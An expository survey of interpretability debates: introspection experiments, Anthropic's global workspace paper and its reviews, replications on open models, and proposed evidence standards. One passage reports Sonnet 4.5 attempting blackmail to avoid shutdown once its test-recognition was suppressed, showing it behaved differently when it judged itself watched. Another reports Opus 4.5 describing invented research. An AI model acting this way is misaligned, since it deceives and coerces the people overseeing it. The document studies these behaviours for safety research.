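Even if a model does detect a change to its activations, it may not be introspecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without altering its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injected thought on these trials too.

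A model might reasonably count an obsession planted by the prompt as an injected thought. Singh and colleagues therefore also offered three answers: a change to the text, a change to the activations, or neither. Llama mostly chose the activations and Qwen mostly chose neither, regardless of what had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient, not that models can't introspect. They argue that even passing the test would not prove introspection, because a simple rule that reports a change whenever activations get too large could also pass.

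Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is a form of introspection, provided that the report depends on the change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. The dispute is therefore partly about what "introspection" means. Both sides can accept that a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain how some open models react to injected vectors. The evidence that these models can identify the content of an injected thought is much weaker, and there is little evidence that they can tell a change to their activations from an odd prompt.

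None of this establishes what happens in Claude. Outsiders can prompt Claude but can't add vectors to its activations, which Singh and colleagues say prevented them from replicating Lindsey's study directly. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of Opus, so outsiders can't judge whether Llama 3.1 405B is a fair match. Defenders of the finding can attribute any failure to repeat it on an open model to differences in size or training, and even a successful replication wouldn't confirm the 20% figure for Opus.

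Measuring how far injection shifts Opus's preference between "Yes" and "No" on the control questions would be useful, but only someone with access to the model's internals can do it. Critics therefore depend on Anthropic for the most important tests. The playwright objection was answered because someone in the discussion took it to Lindsey, who ran the new prompt.

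## The 2026 global workspace claim and its reviewers

Anthropic's next large claim about Claude's internals came in July 2026, when Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They also released code for the paper's main method, which gave critics more to examine than they had with the previous claim. The title refers to a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, many specialised brain systems work in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read.

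The paper argues that language models have developed something similar to a global workspace. It claims that models can put a small part of what they represent into words, keep it active when asked, and reason with it, while most of their processing runs automatically. It takes no position on whether models have experiences.

Anthropic invited three reviews and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The reviewers were the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory; Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious; and Neel Nanda, whose team also repeated some of the experiments on an open model.

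### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t, and the output is the final layer's residual stream at the same or a later position t′. The lens averages this table over positions and over 1,000 texts:

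J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation h, the researcher computes

softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W is the matrix that turns the final vector into one score per token. The result is a ranked list of words.

The averaging removes effects that depend on the particular text. Suppose a nudge along one direction raises the score of "Paris" by 2 in one text and lowers it by 2 in another. The average is 0, so the lens gives that direction no weight for "Paris". A direction that raises the score by 1 in both texts has an average of 1, so the lens does give it weight.

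An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to the intermediate activation, which amounts to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix. This works better in late layers than in early ones, where the model may use different directions for the same concept. The tuned lens instead learns a linear map that predicts the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer early instead of the steps before it.

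### What J-space is

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, called a lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of points made by adding up a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so the lens vectors together may span the whole stream. J-space is therefore neither a separate compartment nor a subspace, though some early readers assumed it was.

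In a two-dimensional example with lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), if only one vector is allowed at a time, J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The nearest point in J-space to the activation (3, 0.5) is (3, 0), which is the activation's J-space component. The remainder, (0, 0.5), lies on the second ray, so the part "outside" J-space can itself point towards a word. If two vectors are allowed at a time, there is no remainder. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on the number of vectors is somewhat arbitrary.

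In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, the J-space component accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations, beyond what random vectors could explain. It carried recognisable content only in layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

The main experiments exchange one concept for another in an activation h. If V is the matrix whose columns are the two concepts' lens vectors, and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, then c = V⁺h gives the coordinates of h along those vectors. The researcher swaps the two coordinates to get c′ and replaces h with h + V(c′ − c), which leaves the component of h perpendicular to both vectors unchanged.

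Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, similar swaps made the expected new answer the model's top answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

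A workspace should also make the same information available for many purposes. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed accordingly. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

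The next question was whether the J-space component matters more than the rest of the activation. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers estimated the direction of the unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. They then split this direction in two:

| What the swap changed | Answers that changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 60% |
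| The J-space component (about 10–15% of the variance) | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their normal values | 6% |

This is stronger evidence than a similar experiment on naming, in which the model chose, say, a sport and then named it. In that experiment, the J-space component succeeded 59% of the time and the remainder 5%. But the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so they should be good at changing which word it outputs, while the definition doesn't guarantee that they will also change how many legs the model attributes to an animal.

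Other tasks did not depend on J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made it name French as the language and give "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. (One reader who tried this swap on an open model found that it sometimes changed the language of the continuation too.)

The broadest test removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Translation and summarising fell below the level of the unaltered Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

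### Four claims in one paper

Nanda separates the paper into four claims and reaches a different verdict on each:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Scientific: models store intermediate results in a "cognitive space" while processing a token | Persuaded |
| Methodological: both lenses can find this space, and the Jacobian lens is better | Persuaded |
| Practical: the lens is useful, for instance in alignment audits | Somewhat persuaded |
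| Philosophical: the space is analogous to a global workspace | No strong opinion |

Separating the claims matters because evidence for one may give little support to another. Swapping the spider for the ant supports the first claim, but doesn't show that an auditor would learn anything from the lens. And the lens could be useful in audits even if the comparison with the brain were entirely wrong.

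On the methodological claim, the paper's own comparisons show that most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later words. When it counts only the next word, it does only slightly better. Nanda would still choose it because about ten short texts are enough to build a usable version.

The practical claim depends on case studies. In one, an auditor gave Opus 4.5 made-up search results reporting that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and described invented research progress instead. While it processed the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests it took the results for a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate it). Nanda had not thought of that explanation and counts the case as strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses.

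He was less convinced by an experiment on blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the scenario was a test. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". After that, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 runs. They concluded that recognising the test had been one cause of its good behaviour.

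Nanda points out that the intervention also makes the model less likely to write those words. A model that never writes "this is a test" can't reason from that sentence. Banning the words from its output, which would be an easy control to run, might therefore have a similar effect without changing whether the model silently recognises the test. He still expects some real effect, since the original runs contained no blackmail even when the model did not mention a test.

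To be useful as a detector, the lens also has to beat simpler methods. An independent researcher tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, using multiple-choice questions with a planted hint towards a wrong answer. The task was to tell whether the model had followed the hint when its written reasoning did not mention the hint. The lens produced good hypotheses but did not beat a classifier that counted words in the transcript. The test covered only one small model and one kind of behaviour, but the result fits Nanda's expectation that the lens will raise many false alarms.

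### Getting to Paris without France

The scientific claim depends heavily on two-step questions, and Nanda considered another way a model might answer them. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might work out that the country is France and then look up its capital. Or it might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city, without identifying the country.

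To see why a swap could succeed in the second case, suppose that a model has four perpendicular directions of length 1, for French, Chinese, capital and country. Each name is the sum of two of them:

- France = French + country
- Paris = French + capital
- China = Chinese + country
- Beijing = Chinese + capital

"Champagne" supplies French and "capital city" supplies capital, so the activation is French + capital. Its match with each name, measured by the dot product, is 2 for Paris, 1 for France and Beijing, and 0 for China. The model answers Paris. France also scores above zero, so it may show up in the lens even though the model never used France as a step.

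Now swap France for China using the formula above. In this example the swap subtracts the France vector and adds the China vector:

(French + capital) − (French + country) + (Chinese + country) = Chinese + capital.

The model answers Beijing, just as it would if it had looked up the capital of China. Swapping Paris directly for Beijing gives exactly the same activation. If models work this way, the two swaps should be about equally effective at each layer.

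In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, and it was more effective in the middle layers. We would expect this if the model first identifies the country and then uses it. The result also counts against the simpler explanation that the vectors for France and Paris happen to be similar.

The comparison is an average over successful swaps, though, so some questions could still have been answered by the shortcut. This is most likely for pairs such as France and Paris. It is harder to see how a single general direction could turn both "spider" into "8" and "ant" into "6".

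Nanda found other experiments even harder to explain away. In one, Sonnet 4.5 had planned to end a line of verse with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "the morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it. In another, Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's ranking at successively later layers, and separate patching experiments showed that the same layers mattered for the calculation.

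### The replication on Qwen

Nanda's team built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 short texts. They had to write new test questions suited to that model, so the replication was not exact. Nanda reports these results:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying a sentence | Moderate success |
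| Grouping layers by how similar their lens vectors are | Similar blocks, but less clean, with two or three overlapping middle bands |
| Concepts shared between languages | Repeated, for both reading and swapping |
| Recognising typos | Repeated |
| Word associations | Low scores, which the team attributes to accepting only one right answer |
| Two-step factual recall | Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always did better |
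| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

The recall result is the opposite of Anthropic's. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. If so, at least one model may actually use the shortcut to answer some of these questions. He suggests that the two outright failures may be due to mistakes by the team or to Qwen being less capable.

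These explanations are plausible, but his summary that the team "replicated the core claims" is generous. Three of the experiments he had found most persuasive in Claude tested rhymes, arithmetic and two-step recall. On Qwen, two of these failed and the third was ambiguous. The clearest success was with languages, where he had warned that Anthropic's result might be spurious, partly because English words may score higher in the lens for being common. The replication gives good evidence that the lens finds something meaningful in another company's model, but much less evidence that Qwen stores the steps of its reasoning there.

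The team also found something new in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the lens after ambiguous sentences, including puns and crossword clues. Steering Qwen away from them made it less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda calls this finding preliminary. The team chose the prompts by hand, two for each kind of task, and steering can also disrupt a model in other ways.

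### All-or-none entry

Dehaene and Naccache were enthusiastic about the philosophical claim and called the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They also listed what was missing, most importantly ignition, a sudden and self-amplifying burst of brain activity that marks the moment when something becomes conscious. An image at the limit of visibility sometimes triggers this widespread activity and sometimes fades away. They proposed showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast to see whether J-space switches on abruptly while earlier layers respond in proportion to the contrast.

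Gurnee and colleagues added a related experiment during the review. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' input vectors, (1 − α)e_B + αe_A. As they raised α from 0 to 1, they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for country B to its value for country A. In early layers, the movement roughly followed α. From about layer 38 on their 100-point scale, which was also where the workspace started according to other measures, the activation stayed close to its value for country B and then jumped to its value for country A.

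This shows a sharp choice between two interpretations, but it isn't quite the test the reviewers proposed. A blend of France and China always contains a strong signal for some country, whereas a faint image may leave no impression. The jump also appeared in the activation as a whole, and developed only somewhat faster in J-space. Gurnee and colleagues cite Janiak and colleagues, who had earlier found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models. A network that has to treat a word as one country or another might develop such boundaries whether or not it has a workspace.

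The reviewers also questioned the workspace's capacity. The first estimate was about 25 active lens vectors at a time, while people can hold perhaps three or four items in working memory. In an added experiment, the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read were visible anywhere in the workspace layers, and one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list was visible after the first few words, including animals the model had not read yet, so the lens was evidently showing the category rather than a memory of the list. The experiment makes the capacity look much smaller than the first estimate, although Butlin and colleagues caution that the lens can't count concepts with no single-token name.

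Another added test came from research on conscious control. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, then was asked to name either that country or a different one. Removing the lens vector for France in the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when asked for a different country, it answered "France" about five times as often. The model seems to need an early representation of the word to suppress it. Whether or not this result bears on consciousness, the comparison with the brain suggested an experiment whose outcome was not obvious in advance.

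### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin and colleagues divide the philosophical claim further, into three claims of increasing strength:

- **A privileged set:** some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- **A privileged stream:** these representations also form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it is used.
- **A global workspace:** the stream also connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them.

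They find strong evidence for the set. They see promising signs for the stream but are not convinced. Representations useful for arithmetic and for creative writing might each become available through a separate mechanism and have little influence on each other. The lens would still find both, since both affect later words.

This also weakens one of the paper's structural arguments. Gurnee and colleagues found that the next layer's neurons amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and took this as a sign of broadcasting. But Butlin and colleagues point out that the method selects directions for their effect on the output, so those directions should be expected to have large effects inside the network.

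More specific evidence comes from ablating attention heads. The researchers selected the 1% of workspace-layer heads that best copied lens vectors from one position to another. Ablating these heads reduced the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while ablating random heads from the same layers did not lower it. This suggests a shared mechanism, which a stream requires. Butlin and colleagues would still want to know whether these heads carry all of J-space or only fragments of it, because the published scores are averages.

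The third claim has the least support. The paper does not identify separate modules, and a transformer has no loops within a single pass like those that sustain the workspace in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that successive layers may partly substitute for loops and that the model can also read back the text it has written.

### Tests on GPT-2 and Llama

Since July, other researchers have used the released method on open models. One compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium by checking how highly each ranked the word the model was about to produce. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. It was also better at predicting words up to five positions later. Building the Jacobian lens from 150 texts instead of 30 made no real difference.

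The comparison is a poor test of Anthropic's main claim. A lens that shows "spider" when the model is about to say "8" scores worse on this measure, although it has done what it was designed to do. The Jacobian lens was also bad at predicting the next word in Sonnet 4.5 until the last few layers. Predicting later words is closer to the lens's purpose, but the claim is about concepts that never appear in the text.

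Another problem is that GPT-2 medium has only 355 million parameters and may not be able to answer enough two-step questions for a fair trial. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have a workspace. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The result still shows that the Jacobian correction isn't an improvement for every model and purpose. A fairer test would use a somewhat larger model and compare how well the two lenses reveal known intermediate steps.

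Another independent researcher investigated what lies outside J-space in Llama 3.3 70B. The researcher split concept vectors into a J-space part and a remainder, injected each separately and asked the model what it noticed, as in the introspection experiments. The model named the concept 80% of the time for the J-space part and never for the remainder. A natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, identified the concept from either part. The remainder also affected the model's predictions, greatly raising the probability of the concept's name on neutral text.

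The researcher chose the boundary between what the model can and can't report after seeing results, so this is weaker support for that boundary than it looks. The researcher ranked directions by their effect on the output and counted the top r as J-space. With r = 200 and 16 concepts, the pattern was reversed. The model named the concept about half the time for the remainder and never for the J-space part. The clean result appeared at r = 2,000, after the researcher had tried several values. It needs to be repeated on new concepts with r fixed beforehand.

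The study also defined J-space differently from Anthropic. It used an ordinary subspace formed by the top 2,000 directions, while Anthropic's J-space consists of combinations of a few lens vectors. So the experiment can't confirm that the model is unable to report what lies outside Anthropic's J-space. It does suggest that an activation can contain a concept and influence the model's words without the model being able to name the concept when asked.

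### The objection to psychological words

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel attacked the whole framing in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that the paper drops most of what global workspace theory originally required, such as modules and loops, and keeps what naturally goes with the ability to report. If a theory equates consciousness with reportable information, and researchers also use reports to detect consciousness, no observation can contradict the theory, and Hoel calls such a theory unfalsifiable and trivial.

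Hoel's objection is strong against inferring consciousness from J-space, but weaker against the claims about how the model works, because those could have turned out false. Hoel asks how reportability could fail to involve internal reasoning. But the Spanish experiment shows that a model's ability to report something can be separate from its use of it. The word "Spanish" was visible in the lens, and the model was using the fact that the text was Spanish, yet changing the lens vector did not stop it from continuing in Spanish.

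Hoel also criticises how the paper sets the boundaries of the workspace. Near the output, the lens mostly shows the next word, and the researchers exclude those layers from the workspace. They concede that this boundary was "somewhat post-hoc" and that they have no principled way to tell a workspace representation from a planned output. Hoel adds that someone else's analysis of open models did not find the three sharp blocks of layers seen in Sonnet 4.5. He is careful not to rely too much on that analysis, but it is consistent with the less distinct blocks in Qwen. The researchers say that the transition is more gradual in some models, and that showing only some of the layers makes it look sharper than it is.

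Psychological words can also make a result sound stronger as people pass it on. In one experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept appeared in the lens anyway. The word "damn" also appeared, in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the model before its training as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this "a trace of metacognition", but say they have not shown that the failure caused "damn" to appear, since the instruction alone might have done so. Their data can hardly separate the two explanations, because the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial and there were almost no successes to compare. Yet Dehaene and Naccache list the result under error monitoring and describe the word as appearing after the model fails to comply.

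The results on experience carry a similar risk. When the researchers removed the strongest lens vectors, Sonnet 4.5 described its own processing in flat, mechanical language. The same thing happened when it described a person waiting by the phone for bad news, which weakens the case that J-space contains whatever lies behind the model's reports of experience. Gurnee and colleagues report both results and accept that the effect isn't specific to the model. A plainer description is that the intervention removes language about feelings in general.

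### If "workspace" had another name

Suppose the paper had called its discovery a store of intermediate results. The lack of modules and loops would no longer be an objection, since nobody would expect a store to have them. The ignition experiment would be an interesting fact about how models handle ambiguous words, not a test that the claim had to pass. Hoel's argument about unfalsifiable theories of consciousness would no longer apply. Other criticisms would remain, and researchers could do something about each of them:

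| Remaining criticism | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Some two-step answers may come from a shortcut | Comparing the two swaps layer by layer on questions like the one about the spider, where a shortcut is unlikely |
| The reasoning results did not repeat well on Qwen | Testing rhymes and arithmetic on several open models that can do both reliably |
| The border between intermediate results and planned output is post hoc | Defining the border in advance and applying it to new models |
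| Removing words about testing may only change what the model writes | Banning the same words from the output and counting blackmail attempts |
| The lens sees only concepts with single-token names | Building lens vectors for longer phrases, which Anthropic has begun to do |
| The lens may mislead auditors | Measuring false alarms on cases where the right answer is known |

The lens has limitations that a new name would not fix. Gurnee and colleagues say that they can't make sense of some of its readings, that a list of words doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another, and that they don't know what determines which information enters J-space. They also warn that a harmful habit could become automatic and bypass J-space, so monitoring J-space would not be enough to rule out misaligned behaviour.

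It is hard to find a neutral name for J-space. Nanda, who sets the philosophical claim aside, calls it a "cognitive space" and a "working memory". The second term also comes from psychology, where it implies holding information over time. J-space does much less of this, because a transformer can use attention to retrieve information from earlier positions.

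## What criticism has changed in the rules of evidence

The workspace paper contains several tests that critics had requested for years. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the variance that random vectors could explain, compared the heads they ablated with random heads from the same layers, and changed activations as well as reading them. However, researchers follow only some of the many other standards critics have proposed when they test their own claims.

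### Checks that caught on and checks that didn't

Only individual papers and a few small audits show what researchers do in practice, so the last column gives examples of use rather than rates of use.

| Check | Early proponents | Use in later work |
|---|---|---|
| Changing activations as well as probing them | Elazar and colleagues, 2020 | Lindsey, Quirke, and Gurnee and colleagues all relied on interventions |
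| Comparing with random networks or directions | Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Gurnee and colleagues did this; Tigges and colleagues did too, but left it out of their abstract |
| Control tasks for probes | Hewitt and Liang, 2019 | Still in use in 2026, in versions aimed at particular shortcuts |
| Comparing with the best simple method | Casper, 2023 | Central to the 2025 trials of sparse autoencoders |
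| Causal scrubbing | Redwood Research, 2022 | Few adopters |
| Listing the assumptions behind a causal claim | Lin and Liu, 2026 | No dedicated section in any paper they audited |

Differences in effort probably explain part of this pattern. A random baseline requires running the same code again, and a control task requires relabelling the data. Causal scrubbing requires researchers to specify what every component does, and then tends to make their explanation look worse.

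### An audit of stated assumptions

Lin and Liu use the term "identification assumptions" for the conditions under which a measured effect supports a causal claim. For example, a large patching effect supports a claim about how a model normally works only if the patch didn't activate a pathway that is normally inactive. They complain that papers report a validation score, such as faithfulness, as if it established the causal claim by itself.

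For the main audit, one coder scored ten hand-picked papers on four questions:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 8 implicitly causal, 2 explicitly causal without a stated basis |
| Does the main text state its identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all |
| Does the paper test whether its assumptions could be false? | 0 fully, 3 in part, 7 not at all |
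| Does a validation score stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no |

The zero in the second row is less striking than it looks, because interpretability has never had a convention of including such a section, and six of the papers discussed some assumptions elsewhere. The last row is more informative, because the only two papers that clearly separated validation from identification were critiques of other people's methods.

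Two coders then scored 30 papers from their abstracts and publication details. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, they agreed 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With raw agreement of 57%, the reported kappa of 0.26 implies chance agreement of about 42%. Kappa was between 0.43 and 0.56 on the other three questions. When another person recoded the disclosure question, agreement with the existing labels was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.08. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers that used a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements. They present these counts as rough and don't claim to have measured how common the problem is.

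Criticism may have changed practice in activation patching. Under the stricter rule, the substitution occurred in only two of seven papers on activation patching, compared with all six on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction. Lin and Liu attribute the lower rate to published work on patching illusions. However, seven papers is a small sample, and some may be critiques themselves. In the ten-paper audit, the paper that exposed the subspace illusion counts as a patching paper.

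### Checking the audit against its sources

The audit has other errors besides the miscounted heads in the indirect object circuit. Lin and Liu record that Wang and colleagues tested no assumption. But the first assumption Lin and Liu list for activation patching is that the circuit is complete, and Wang and colleagues tested this and reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The entry should be at least "in part". Lin and Liu also fault Wang and colleagues for not engaging with the subspace illusion, which Makelov and colleagues described only a year later.

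Several other descriptions are wrong too:

- The audit has Bricken and colleagues studying features in GPT-2, but they used a transformer with a single layer.
- It has Huang and colleagues ablating single neurons on the assumption that these were suitable causal units. They actually swapped in activations from other texts to test whether neurons had the causal role that their labels implied.
- It describes Makelov and colleagues as getting the same change in behaviour from an orthogonal direction. Their main experiments instead split one direction into a part that later layers can read and a part that they can't.

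None of these mistakes affects the finding that no paper had a dedicated section, but they make the finer scores less trustworthy, especially since one person assigned all of those scores in the main audit. Lin and Liu released the evidence behind each score so that others could challenge it.

### The disclosure rule

Lin and Liu borrow their remedy from econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect are expected to state what would have to be true for their data to show it. Under their rule, an interpretability paper would:

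1. state in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that supports the claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one;
4. give a test of each assumption, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a finding that would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

Their worked example applies the rule to the indirect object circuit and lists three assumptions. Published results make it possible to fill in the rest of the form:

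| Assumption | Evidence so far | Conclusion if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit contains every route to the answer | Wang and colleagues found a subset of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently | The heads do much of the work, but other parts contribute |
| Patching doesn't activate silent routes | On other tasks, Liu and Chen found that few standard patches relied on unusual activity, though their check can miss cases | The patch shows what a route can do, not what it normally does |
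| The logit difference captures the behaviour | It compares only two names, and the right one had an average probability of 49% | The circuit explains the choice between the names, not why the model predicts a name |

The completed form replaces "this is how the model does it" with narrower claims that the evidence supports better, but it doesn't refute the circuit. A reader could have worked out the same claims from the original paper and its successors, though only by reading several of those papers closely.

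Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers should learn to tell real assumptions from those stated as a formality. They also accept that econometricians still argue about identification. The rule would make it easier to see what a dispute is about, but wouldn't necessarily settle it.

### Review that continues after publication

An assumption that looks safe when a paper is published can fail two years later, so Lan and colleagues want a public platform where review continues indefinitely. It would collect results that rarely become papers, such as failed replications, small corrections and half-finished experiments. One of their examples is Variengien's rescoring of the indirect object circuit with causal scrubbing, which appeared in a comment on a forum post, where anyone who read only the paper would have missed it.

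On the platform, users would link each claim to the particular plots, experiments and assumptions it depends on. If someone showed that one of these was wrong, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. Users would also debate proposed guidelines on public pages. Lan and colleagues offer two tables of examples, from which these are taken:

| Risk | Guideline |
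|---|---|
| An explanation fails on broader data | Test it on altered inputs and on data held back from the analysis |
| Researchers show only favourable examples | Use random samples or all the data, and report negative cases |
| The method finds structure in anything | Run it on null baselines |
| Patching results depend on the corrupted prompt | Try several kinds of prompt and report how the results vary |
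| A feature skips cases that its label covers | Measure how many it misses |
| Steering stops working on new kinds of input | Test it on varied benchmarks |

These guidelines come directly from earlier criticism, and Lan and colleagues call them high-level and well known. They also warn that passing a checklist can give "a false sense of rigor", so they want guidelines to be minimal, open to revision and only one part of how a study is judged.

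A rule in their own paper shows why the warning is needed. They count a circuit as minimal only if removing any single component makes it behave less like the model. In the earlier example of a network with two copies of its input, A and B, removing either copy changes nothing on ordinary inputs, so the correct circuit fails this rule and a circuit with A alone passes. Wang and colleagues' more complex minimality criterion avoids this error.

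The platform is still a proposal. Lan and colleagues write that it depends on active users, whom they have yet to recruit. Those users would also need to agree on basic terms, because the paper reverses a common convention. It uses "replication" for repeating the same study and "reproduction" for repeating it under different conditions.

### Networks with known answers

Reviewers could settle more disputes if they knew what a network computes. Benchmarks built for this purpose contain networks whose mechanisms the designers fixed in advance. InterpBench (2024) is a collection of such networks, called semi-synthetic transformers. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025) ranks methods on public leaderboards.

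When a network's true circuit is known, a researcher can count a search's mistakes instead of estimating faithfulness. Suppose the true circuit has 20 connections and a search returns 25, of which 15 are right. The search has found 75% of the circuit, and 40% of what it returned is wrong. On a natural network, where the true circuit is unknown, the same search might have produced a high faithfulness score without revealing either error.

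Even for compiled transformers like those Miller and colleagues examined, the right answer can depend on the question. Artificial cases can also be too easy. The autoencoder that did best on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data recovered far fewer of the true directions when some were much rarer than others. A good benchmark result therefore shows that a method can work, and a bad one is a strong reason to doubt it, but neither establishes a particular claim about a model whose mechanisms nobody designed.

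### Thresholds fixed in advance

Researchers can also guard against reinterpreting a disappointing result by deciding beforehand what would count as success. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did this for a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that reads strings of brackets and tracks, among other things, how deeply they are nested. McCann's explanation of the network was an annotated version of its trained weights.

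| What McCann measured | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the network's outputs and those of the exact algorithm | Below 0.0001 | Failed, at 1.74 times the limit |
| Gap between the weights of the explanation and the network | Below 0.001 | Passed, because the explanation was made from those weights |
| Correlation between predicted and measured effects of patching | Above 0.99 | Passed, by a mathematical identity |
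| Correlation between predicted and measured effects of ablation | Above 0.99 | Passed, by the same identity |

The identity arises from a change of plan. McCann had intended to predict each component's effect with attribution patching, a quick estimate based on the gradient. Across five networks, these predictions had correlations with the measured effects of between −0.63 and 0.59. McCann replaced them with integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along the whole path from a component's average activation ā to its actual activation a. If f is the loss as a function of that activation, then

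∫₀¹ f′(ā + t(a − ā)) (a − ā) dt = f(a) − f(ā).

The right-hand side is the quantity a researcher measures by replacing the activation with its average, so the "prediction" matches the measurement whether or not the explanation is correct.

McCann acknowledges that three of the four pass-or-fail results give no information about the mechanism, but the paper is less careful about its changes of plan. It describes a different training penalty as the project's only deviation from the original proposal, although the project also replaced the predictor and the intended way of building the explanation. Fixing a threshold stops researchers from lowering it, but they can still change what they measure against it.

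The same thresholds were more useful when McCann applied them to networks trained from other random starting points. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, clearly below the thresholds. McCann looked for the reason and reached the paper's main finding, that these networks hold similar information in coordinates rotated relative to each other.

### Who does the checking

Much of the checking so far has come from researchers who wanted to use a method themselves, or from people commenting in forums. Second Look Research, which Lan and colleagues mention, aims to make checking a regular job by producing open-source replications of interpretability and other AI safety research. The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory announced the Second Look fellowship as one of two programmes for summer 2026 in *Summer AI safety opportunities at UChicago XLab*.

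The studies the fellows replicated included one linking adversarial attacks on image classifiers to superposition. They ran into incomplete code, unreleased code, and settings that differed from those in the paper. Once a replication works, repeating it on a new model is much cheaper. The organisation therefore planned a pilot in which a part-time student would rerun selected experiments whenever a new model came out, usually for no more than $5,000 per paper.

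When researchers rerun an experiment on a new model, the model may have been trained on the original paper. A changed result might then reflect familiarity with the test instead of a change in the property it measures. Private versions of the test would help, but they take time to build and are harder for others to check.

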